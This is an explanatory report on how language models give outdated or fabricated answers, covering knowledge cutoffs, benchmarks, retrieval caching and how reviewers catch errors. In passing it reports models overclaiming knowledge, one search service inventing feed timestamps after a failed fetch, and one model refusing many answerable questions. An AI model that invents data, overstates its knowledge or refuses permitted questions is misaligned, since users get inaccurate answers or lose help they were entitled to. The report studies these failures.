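# How well human reviewers catch outdated or wrong answers from language models

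## What makes an answer out of date, and what a reviewer can check it against

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar, and many people now ask them questions they would once have looked up or asked a colleague. Some of the wrong answers they get used to be right, but a court has since changed the law, for example, or a medical body has withdrawn its advice, and the model still gives the old answer. Other answers were never right. Both kinds appear in the same confident wording as correct answers, and the job of telling them apart falls largely to people, who may have little to check them against besides the text itself and their own memory.

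### How a model holds facts, and where they stop

Developers train a model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts that text well. This procedure does not store facts as separate entries. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, that the closest a model comes to holding a fact is a tendency for certain words to follow certain others. Given an unfinished sentence about the year the Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence, a model can supply "1776" because the training text made that continuation likely. When the training text contained little about a subject, the model still produces a next word in the same way, and the sentence reads just as smoothly.

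A fact in this form has no date or source attached. Serrano and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was no practical way to trace a sentence of output to the training documents behind it. A person who doubts the sentence therefore has to find a source independently.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. After training, the model's weights don't change until the developer trains it further. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dated Data* that retraining costs far too much for a model to keep up with a source like Wikipedia, which somebody edits about every two seconds.

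A model's stated cutoff date can also make it look more current than it is. Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a subject or source actually matches. They estimated it by finding which monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles a model predicted best. The RedPajama models best predicted versions from 2019, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. This is partly because recent web crawls pick up a lot of old text, including old copies of the same articles. As an example of the harm, Cheng and colleagues describe a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 but knowledge of the tax code that matches 2022.

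Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates cutoffs from outside, lists three dates for each model: the developer's, the one the model gives when asked, and the measured one. For Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024, the developer's date was August 2023, the model's answer was 2021, and the measured date was January 2023. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, the developer gave no date, the model's answer was September 2023, and the measured date was July 2024.

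Many current systems search for documents and place them in the model's input before it writes an answer, which is then called retrieval-augmented. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to answering with the book open. The answer can therefore be as current as the documents, but may be no more current.

### Outdated, fabricated, unsupported

A change in the law can make a model's answer out of date. Under the Chevron doctrine, which dated from 1984, American courts generally had to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute that was silent or ambiguous on the point at issue, even if the judges would have read it differently. On June 28, 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled Chevron and told courts to exercise their own independent judgement. The answer "courts must defer to reasonable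 agency interpretations" was correct until that day. The Supreme Court itself had not deferred to an agency under the doctrine since 2016, but lower courts relied on it until it was overruled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

If a model writes that sentence today, the sentence is an outdated claim, meaning one that was true at some earlier date but is false at the time of the answer. A 2015 administrative law textbook would still back it up. If the model cites the textbook, the citation is genuine and the sentence is also a supported claim, meaning one that the cited document states, whether or not the document is still right.

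A fabricated claim was never true and has no source. For example, a model might invent a 2025 ruling in which the Court brought back Chevron, complete with a case name and docket number. Serrano and colleagues recount a similar incident from early 2023, in which two American lawyers used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that cited nonexistent precedents. The judge fined both lawyers.

An answer can also be true but unsupported by the document it cites. For example, it is correct that courts no longer defer to agencies, but the 1984 Chevron opinion doesn't support that claim. A reviewer who checks only whether claims match their citations would reject an answer that cites Chevron for it, and pass the outdated answer that cites the old textbook. Those decisions are right if the task is to check citations, but they would mislead someone who wants to know the current law.

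Researchers classify these cases differently and define "hallucination" in different ways. Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools, judge separately whether an answer is correct and whether its sources support it. They call an answer a hallucination if it contains false information or wrongly claims that a source supports it. That definition includes outdated answers. One of their examples of hallucination comes from a trial before the main study, in which Lexis+ AI, a research tool that answers from retrieved legal documents, gave the "undue burden" test from *Casey* as the standard for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022.

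*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as text that conflicts with the model's training data or with the material in its input. An answer that matches the training data but is wrong because the world has since changed does not count. In the paper's example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games have taken place. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of how well models detect scientific errors, also describes the terminology as inconsistent, and separates faithfulness to a source from correctness about the world.

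A "hallucination rate" can therefore include or exclude outdated answers, and a reader has to look up which. The distinction also matters in practice because the remedies differ. Bang and colleagues observe that training a model to decline when it is uncertain reduces invention but adds no knowledge. Giving it documents does add knowledge, but the documents may be old. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) stress that a genuine document is enough to cause such a failure, without any forged or malicious text, once the conditions under which it was valid have changed. They too use Chevron as an example. Their other cases include routine beta-blockers for some heart attack patients, which was standard advice until medical bodies withdrew or narrowed it, and software instructions for functions that the maker has since replaced.

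### Who reviews, and with what

A reviewer here means any person who judges whether a model's answer is correct. Some are raters whom developers or their contractors pay to score answers or choose the better of two. Others are professionals who check a draft before it goes out under their own name. For a lawyer, this includes checking that no court has overruled a case in the draft, which *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for models, describes as confirming that the case is still "good law". Magesh and colleagues note that lawyers remain ultimately responsible for supervising their work product, whatever tool helped to write it. Most reviewers are ordinary users, who can choose whether to check an answer. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites research in which users base their trust in AI on fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlook accuracy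 when nobody corrects the answer.

The resources these people have for checking an answer vary more than their job titles suggest. A rater may have a search engine or nothing at all, and a hospital doctor may have the current guideline at hand but no time to read it. The table shows what each resource lets a reviewer check in principle, which can be much more than reviewers check in practice.

| What the reviewer has | Outdated claim | Fabricated claim | Claim that the cited document does not contain |
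|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text | Shows only if the text gives away an old date | Shows only if the text contradicts itself | Does not show |
| Own knowledge | Shows if the reviewer has heard of the change | Shows if the reviewer knows the field well | Shows if the reviewer remembers the document |
| The cited documents | Does not show if the documents are as old as the claim | Shows if the document does not exist or lacks the claim | Shows |
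| Open search | Shows if the reviewer looks for something newer | Shows, though proving an absence takes time | Shows if the search finds the document |
| An AI assistant | Depends on the assistant's own cutoff and sources | Depends on the assistant's knowledge and sources | Depends on whether the assistant has the document |

Review without sources, covered in the top two rows of the table, means judging an answer from its text and one's own knowledge, with no documents and no search. Outdated and fabricated claims differ most in the row for cited documents. Opening the citation is the natural way to catch a fabricated claim, and it would have saved the two lawyers. But opening the 2015 textbook would not expose the Chevron error. To catch that, a reviewer has to know or suspect that something happened after the book went to press, and then look for it.

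A reviewer's own knowledge can also be out of date. A lawyer who studied administrative law in 2010 and has handled only divorces since may remember the same outdated rule that the model gives, and be reassured by its answer. Reviewers who know only part of a change may instead reject a correct answer. In *Loper Bright*, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* but left standing its earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the one in *Chevron* itself. A reviewer who remembers only that *Chevron* was overruled might strike out a correct sentence saying that those holdings still stand.

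### Counting what reviewers catch

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers they reject. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers, 20 wrong and 80 correct, and rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 4 of the correct ones. The catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

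Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every wrong answer but also rejects every correct one. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The reviewer in the example judges 88 of the 100 answers correctly, but someone who accepted all of them unread would score 80. The reviewer also approves 84 answers, 8 of which are wrong. Those 8 approvals are instances of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer or advice when it is wrong.

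Papers on the subject use "false positive" in opposite senses, and the difference can reverse a conclusion. In some, a positive is an answer the reviewer flags as an error, so a false positive is a correct answer rejected, and the rate in the example is 5%. In others, a positive is an answer the reviewer accepts as correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer accepted, and the rate for the same reviewer on the same answers is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The terms "catch rate" and "false alarm rate" avoid the ambiguity. Most experiments with reviewers have used invented errors, and catch rates for those may not apply to outdated claims, which were once true and which the reviewer may well have learned as true.

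When paid raters miss an outdated answer, the mistake also affects the model's training. Serrano and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning from human feedback turns a judgement such as "answer A is preferable to answer B" into a signal for adjusting the model's weights. Suppose one answer states the Chevron rule, the other states the law after *Loper Bright*, and the rater has no sources and learned the subject before 2024. If the rater prefers the familiar answer, the training signal favours the law as it stood before June 2024.

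## Tests of models that answer from memory

The older a model's knowledge is, the more outdated answers its reviewers have to catch. Researchers measure that age by testing models without a search tool, so every answer has to come from the weights. Lazaridou and colleagues reported in 2021 that models did worse on text from after their training period. FreshQA, a test set from 2023, groups questions by how often their answers change. Developers have long since replaced the models in those studies. Later, more precise tests identify which date a model's knowledge of a subject matches and how far that date is from the stated cutoff.

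### Reading a date from word probabilities

Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs without asking the models any questions. They scored how well a model predicted a document by its perplexity, which depends on the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i, given the words before it) )

Here N is the number of words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words). If a model gives every word in a passage a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. At 1 in 5 it is 5. Low perplexity means that the passage resembles what the model saw in training. The method then has four steps:

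1. Take Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles and download a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Run the first 512 tokens of every version through the model and compute the perplexity.
3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and average the rest. This keeps out oddities, such as an article that was only a redirect page for one month.
4. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between models, and take the lowest month as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

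The low point is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates. It fell in the same place for small and large versions of the same model, and when they used 100 articles instead of 5,000.

The method was tested on GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, whose training data is known. All three were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes three copies of Wikipedia as of March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from about that date. The method also worked on *New York Times* articles, which accumulate over time instead of changing. Perplexity rose on articles from early 2020 onward, which is when the Pile's web data ends.

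### Why old versions outweigh new ones

Cheng and colleagues examined RedPajama in the most detail. Its knowledge of Wikipedia matched Wikipedia as of 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. They searched that data for text resembling their Wikipedia articles and identified the monthly version closest to each result. More than 80% of the results were versions from before 2023.

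Most of the old text came from web crawls. RedPajama's data included five crawls made between 2019 and 2023 by Common Crawl, which publishes copies of large parts of the web. It also included C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. A 2023 crawl can contain Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, partly because other websites republish the articles.

Developers delete repeated text before training, but the programs they use look for matching strings and can miss copies of an article that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. They may also keep versions from different years as separate documents. In the RedPajama dataset, older versions often still appeared several times, while the March 2023 version usually appeared only once. If a town changed its mayor in 2021, and eight copies of its article in the training data name the old mayor while two name the new one, the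 model is trained on the wrong name far more often than on the correct one.

Deduplication can also make a model less current when it works as intended. Deduplicating the Pile removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The version of Pythia trained on the deduplicated data had an earlier effective cutoff than the original, because older copies in the web crawls made up a larger share of the remaining Wikipedia text.

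The gap remains in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on five models with training data up to December 2023 and found effective cutoffs three to just over five years earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, best fitted the May 2019 version of Wikipedia.

They also tried a measurement based on verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was". For a year far enough ahead, "will" or "is" becomes more likely than "was", and the first such year is the model's implied present. Across 13 models, this estimate of when the training data ended was off by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method.

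Van Adrichem and colleagues count those 2.7 years as error, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat the gap as their finding. Both can be right, because a model's training data can end later than the date of the Wikipedia text it contains. If a model's verb tenses fit 2022 but its Wikipedia text fits 2019, it would state old facts in the present tense. However, perplexity is measured over whole passages, and most of an article's wording stays the same from month to month. A best fit in 2019 therefore doesn't prove that the model will give the 2019 answer to a particular question.

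### Dating a model with news questions

Question-and-answer tests are closer to what a user sees, and they work on commercial models whose probabilities are not public. For *LLMLagBench*, researchers at the University of Lodz sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They reviewed the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. For example, they kept a question about who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, but rejected questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

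Each model had to answer briefly, without speculating, and write "I don't know" if it did not know. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against reference answers. The researchers then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find dates where the average shifted. PELT divides the series into stretches with similar scores and adds a penalty for each extra division, so that not every fluctuation is counted as a shift.

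The result was simple for some of the 35 models. xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a single break in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff.

More than half of the models had two or more breaks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The researchers suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from separate training phases, with a main phase that ended in early 2023 and more limited updates after it.

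One reason to doubt this explanation is that the first break falls on February 19 or 26, 2023 for 11 models from nine developers. It seems unlikely that nine companies ended a training phase within a week of each other. The questions may simply have become harder from that point, or the companies may have used the same public web data. The final break for each model is better evidence, since it varies between models and usually comes with a jump in refusals. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for notable world events, also shows fairly steady accuracy for 2015 to 2022 and a clear drop for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs.

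The date also depends on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated American financial facts, such as monthly inflation, share prices and Federal Reserve rate decisions. GPT-5's accuracy held up until the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing for facts dated after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. The table compares these results with the others for two Llama models.

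| Evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's stated cutoff | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Best-fitting Wikipedia version (van Adrichem and colleagues) | May 2019 | Not tested |
| Verb tense (van Adrichem and colleagues) | April 2023 | Not tested |
| News questions (*LLMLagBench*) | March 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Financial facts (Qian and colleagues) | Not tested | Mid-2021 |

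The financial date may be so early because exact monthly figures probably appear in far less text than major news does. Someone who relied on Llama 3.3 for financial figures could get ones that are two and a half years more out of date than the stated cutoff implies.

Stated cutoffs are also sometimes too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, for instance because the developer later trained it on users' preferences between answers. The model's release date is a safer upper limit on how recent its information could be.

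### Answers from scattered years

If a model's training data contains several successive answers to the same question, its cutoff doesn't determine which one it will give. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues studied this in *Set the Clock* (2024) with 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables. None of the questions specified a year, and each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

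Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, with a cutoff of September 2022, scored highest when its answers were marked against the correct ones for 2019. It scored 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022. Comparing each answer with the correct ones for all the years and keeping the best match raised the score to 55.9. Part of that increase is luck, because each question had about 16 different answers and a wrong answer had many chances to overlap with one of them. Still, the size of the increase suggests that many of the wrong answers were outdated, not fabricated.

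Zhao and colleagues then tried to move the model to 2022, which they call temporal alignment. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions and their 2022 answers, raised the score from 17.2 to 27.4. Further training on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, 62% above the original score. They had chosen training questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, and the gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones. This suggests that LLaMA 2 already contained many of the newer answers but was giving older ones. Ordinary instruction training did not produce a similar gain, as Tülu 2, a LLaMA 2 model trained that way, scored 16.2.

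Even after alignment, the model's answers were far from current. It scored 55.4 against the best-matching year, about twice its score for 2022. It was also easier to align to 2019 than to its cutoff year, probably because the training data contained less text about recent facts.

LLaMA 2 is an old model, but later work also finds that a date in the instructions has limited effect. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a different current year in the system prompt (the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's question), the models repeated that year 94.6% of the time but shifted their verb tenses to match it only 1.7% of the time. Instructions to ignore everything after a given date also work only partly. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o succeeded on 65% of factual questions when given a basic instruction of this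 kind. A chatbot that correctly states today's date may therefore still answer as if it were several years earlier.

### Stated cutoffs and the age of a model in use

Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on September 1, 2026, lists June 2026 for both. *Claude Fable 5*, the page for its predecessor, released on June 9, lists January 2026 for both. Anthropic's overview of its current models, which include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, lists June 2026 for each model.

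The gap between cutoff and release was a little over four months for Fable 5 and about two months for Fable 5.1, compared with a little over ten months for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* already described cutoffs as moving closer to release dates in 2025. Anthropic's dates fit that trend, but they come from a single company and are its own figures. The published results of *LLMLagBench* can't be used to check the June 2026 date, because the newest Claude model they include is Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

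Even a model released soon after its training cutoff becomes outdated while it is still in use. Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 1, 2027, when its training data will be more than a year old. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page that covers models up to Fable 5, still lists Claude Opus 3, with a cutoff of August 2023. It includes a warning that models may not know about events after their cutoffs. The warning is useful but doesn't cover the problem that Cheng and Zhao and their colleagues measured, in which a model gives the older version of something that changed before its cutoff.

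### Whether models warn that an answer may be old

A model with old knowledge would do less harm if it flagged answers that might be out of date. The closest evidence comes from tests that invited "I don't know" as an answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of questions about events after its last break, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95%. gpt-oss-120b refused 32% and Google's small Gemma 3 4B refused 13%, so both mostly attempted answers about events they probably had no information on.

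A model that refuses often may still refuse the wrong questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined nearly half of the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, before its stated cutoff. In *TiEBe*, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often refused questions about events well before its cutoff. A user who sees many needless refusals has less reason to take the next one as a sign that something has changed.

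Qian and colleagues compared how many facts models could recall with how often they chose answers that claimed knowledge. Every option in their multiple-choice questions paired a value with either a claim to know it or an admission of guessing. To measure recall, they left out facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining facts correctly but chose a claim to know for only 38% of the full set. Its answers were right 95% of the time when they included a claim to know and 61% of the time when they included an admission of guessing. Two small Qwen models chose a claim to know for about 70% of the facts, but only about 40% of those answers were right, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. A reader could therefore put some trust in GPT-5's claims to know a fact, but almost none in those of the Qwen models.

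GPT-5's answers disclaimed knowledge of nearly every fact from after its measured knowledge cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's answers did so for 78% of such facts, and they kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters past the point where its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

These results probably overstate how well models flag outdated knowledge in ordinary use. The financial questions included a month, and many of the news questions included a date or a recent event, which gave models a reason to decline. But when a user asks whether courts must defer to federal agencies, nothing in the question indicates that the answer the model learned is out of date.

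The Lodz researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. Its answer relied on higher, less protective American thresholds. The answer omitted that 15 µg/dL had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated training cutoff, and included no warning that the information might be old.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are less certain about facts that have changed, which would let software add a warning whenever certainty is low. The study used six fairly small open models and 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. It compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed fact than to a randomly chosen unchanged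 one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. Existing methods, including measures of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible answers, got between 0.49 and 0.57. Warnings based on a model's uncertainty would therefore miss most outdated answers, unless they also appeared on a large share of the correct ones.

Elbadry and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, which did much better, scoring 0.83 to 0.95. They conclude that models carry an internal signal of which facts have expired. A model probably can't register a change that happened after its training, so the classifier may be detecting signs that a change was likely. It also needs access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

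In a more practical approach, Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 to begin each answer with the year of its latest knowledge on that question. This version scored 25.7 for 2022, slightly less than the version trained only on 2022 answers, but it gives the reader a date to check. None of these studies counted how often a model's answers included an unprompted warning that a fact may have changed.

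### Who graded the answers

All of these tests assessed models using information that a reviewer without sources lacks. Cheng and colleagues worked from probabilities, so they needed no grader. Qian and colleagues had models choose an option letter, then compared the choice with the published figure. Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a word-overlap formula. They checked by hand only whether the questions were sound, and 185 of a sample of 200 were.

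Of these tests, only *LLMLagBench* had people judge the models' answers. Two annotators rated the answers to 500 questions to check the automatic grader, and their ratings agreed closely with the grader's (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But they rated each answer against a reference answer, which is much easier than judging it from memory. The results therefore don't show how often a reader who sees only the model's answer would notice that it is wrong or outdated.

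An automatic grader can accept an outdated claim even when it has a reference answer. The Lodz researchers describe a question about when the boxer George Foreman died (March 21, 2025). A model with older training data might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, and they warn that the grader could score that reply highly because it sounds plausible.

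## Tests of models that answer from retrieved documents

Retrieved documents can correct a model's outdated knowledge, but they can also replace newer knowledge with older. If a search returns a 2015 textbook, a model may repeat the *Chevron* rule even if it learned in training that *Loper Bright* overruled it.

### Where age enters a search

A retrieval system gets from a question to an answer in five steps, and old information can enter at each one.

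1. The system searches an index, which is the collection of documents it has gathered. Textbooks, news reports and withdrawn guidelines stay online after the facts change, so an index holds old documents alongside new ones.
2. The system may keep a stored copy of each document as it last downloaded it. If the publisher corrects the page the next morning, the copy stays wrong until the system downloads the page again.
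3. A ranking program sorts passages by how well they match the question. An outdated passage can match as well as a current one, because the two may differ by a single name or number.
4. The system converts the best passages to plain text and places them in the model's input. Anything the conversion drops, which could include a notice that the page is out of date, never reaches the model.
5. The model writes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training. Where these disagree, it has to settle on one version.

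Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that a user, who sees only the finished answer, cannot tell whether an error in a cited answer came from the page, the retrieval or the model. They also found two ways that text is lost during conversion. None of the three services they tested most closely read text that a page adds through JavaScript, and xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a long page. A correction that appears only in the missing text would not reach the answer.

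### Answers from stored copies

Chen and colleagues measured how long AI search services keep using a stored copy of a web page. Between September and November 2026, they put test pages on two websites of their own and asked about them through the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI developer APIs. Each page contained codes that a model could not guess. The researchers asked one question to make the service fetch a page, changed the page, and asked again after a delay. They used the code in the answer to tell which version the model had used, and checked the website's log to see whether the service had fetched the page again.

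OpenAI's service began to give updated answers about 30 minutes after a page changed, while Anthropic's and xAI's services answered from the old version for a day or more. All three also reused copies fetched for other customers, so a user's first question about a page may be answered from a copy that is already hours old. A website can state in its page headers how long others may reuse a copy, but the services largely ignored this. During the study, Anthropic's service began to fetch the test pages again if they carried the strictest setting.

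In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's service downloaded the new version of the page but still answered from the old one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model reads a copy the service has already stored, while the download updates that copy for the next request. They could not confirm this because they could not see inside the service.

They then checked the lag on public websites, using eight addresses that each return a steadily rising number, such as the length of the Ethereum blockchain. They asked for the current value every 45 minutes for about three days. On most addresses, the median answer from Google's service was nearly current, OpenAI's was about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Some answers were much older. For one address that updates every minute, most of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than ten days old.

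One set of wrong answers from Google's service had a different cause. When asked for the latest timestamp in an American earthquake feed, the service failed to fetch the feed in every round. The model then gave timestamps that matched the time of the question except for the year, which was two to four years too early. The feed had never contained those timestamps, so the model had made them up, though a reader might well mistake them for old data.

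These are snapshots of services that change often, and Chen and colleagues mostly tested them through developer interfaces. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused saved copies of pages across users, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page every time. An eight-hour lag can make an answer about a share price or an election count wrong, but it doesn't affect an answer about a legal rule that changed two years ago. For slower changes like that, it matters more whether the search ranks an old document above a new one.

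### How often search finds the old version

To measure this, researchers need questions for which they know both the current answer and the previous one, with a passage that supports each. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large set from monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024. They used a file-comparison program to find the sentences that differed between the two versions of each article. Most edits only change the wording, so they trained a small language model to pick out the edits that changed a fact, using 2,000 sentence pairs that three people had checked. The model was right 96.8% of the time. A larger model then wrote a question for each factual change, with the new and old answers. The two versions of the sentence became the current and outdated passages.

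The result was 96,124 questions and a search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles. Ouyang and colleagues used 10,000 of the questions to see how often each version appeared in the top five results. They tried keyword search, with and without a penalty for older documents, and embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. They also tried a reranker, a model that re-sorts the top results. The keyword rows in the table count whole documents, and the other rows count passages.

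| Search method | Current version in the top five | Outdated version in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 87% | 88% |
| Keyword search with a penalty for age | 70% | 50% |
| Embeddings (BGE-Base) | 70% | 53% |
| Embeddings (BGE-M3) | 73% | 55% |
| Embeddings (BGE-M3) with reranking | 78% | 57% |

Plain keyword search returned the outdated version slightly more often than the current one. The age penalty made outdated results much less common, but it also pushed the current version out of the top five for about one question in six. The embedding models that were better at finding current passages were also better at finding outdated ones, as expected if they measure only what a passage is about.

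The figure of about 50% comes from a collection designed to contain an old version for every question. It does not apply to the web as a whole, where many questions people ask have no outdated answer. The old versions in the collection were also near copies of the new ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated text on the web is more varied, which may make it easier to tell apart from current text.

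### What one old passage does to an answer

Irrelevant passages in the input do little harm. Ouyang and colleagues gave models the current passage with either a single outdated passage or up to six distracting ones, which resembled the question but did not answer it. The input contained the correct answer in both cases, and a language model graded the results.

| Model | Right, with six distracting passages | Wrong, with six distracting passages | Right, with one outdated passage | Wrong, with one outdated passage |
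|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 5% | 83% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 6% | 68% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 5% | 56% | 22% |

In the remaining cases the model said it was unsure. One outdated passage doubled the largest model's wrong answers and more than quadrupled Qwen's, even though the prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

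The models seem to have relied partly on the order of the passages. Llama 3.1 70B got 90% of the questions right when the newest passage came first and 75% when the oldest came first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the newest passage last, getting 70% right, compared with 42% when it came first. A model that compared the dates should have done about equally well either way.

The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, but more often said that they did not know when it found neither outdated nor current ones. Reviewers can recognize that admission as a warning without checking any sources, but they are less likely to see it when the model has retrieved an outdated passage.

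### Correct answers overturned by genuine documents

A model may have learned the current answer in training but then receive an outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues review several years of research on such conflicts. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the names in passages with other names, and later researchers wrote plausible passages that argued for a false answer. Models often gave the answers in these passages. However, the passages were mostly invented, and a model might treat a genuine old guideline differently.

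Ahmed and colleagues therefore collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each case has a question, the answer that is correct now, the answer that used to be correct, and a dated official source. They call an answer poisoned if the model gets the question right with no document and fails to give the current answer after receiving an outdated one. The poisoning rate leaves out questions that the model could not answer in the first place:

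poisoning rate = (right answers that the outdated document overturned) ÷ (all answers that were right without a document)

Twelve models first answered questions without documents. On 33 medical reversals from years before the models' training, accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%. On the recent medical reversals, it ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways, but the drop fits the results of the memory tests.

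The main experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions that each model had answered correctly without the document (53 for Llama and 51 for Qwen). When the input included the outdated recommendation but no instruction about how to use it, Llama no longer gave the correct answer to 30% of its questions, and Qwen to 37%. Ahmed and colleagues then added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation," and the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. In the other three fields, without the instruction, Llama lost 15 to 17% of its correct answers and Qwen 29 to 44%.

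The higher rates partly reflect instruction-following, since the prompt told the model to put the document above its own knowledge. A company that wants a chatbot to answer from its manuals might give a similar instruction. The lower rates are probably a better guide to how a search assistant would answer an ordinary question. The table gives the rates with the instruction for four models, in prompts that also described the document as "most current".

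| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall, and did worse in medicine. GPT-5.5 answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly on its own but abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently under the same instruction, so good knowledge of a subject doesn't prevent the problem. It abandoned a smaller share in law (12 of 46) and in the small samples for software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15).

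Current documents had the opposite effect. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical recommendation with the current one, the models corrected 97 to 100% of their wrong answers, and no correct answer became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 32 of its 33 mistakes. Retrieval helps if the document is current, but the models followed outdated documents for much the same reason that they followed current ones.

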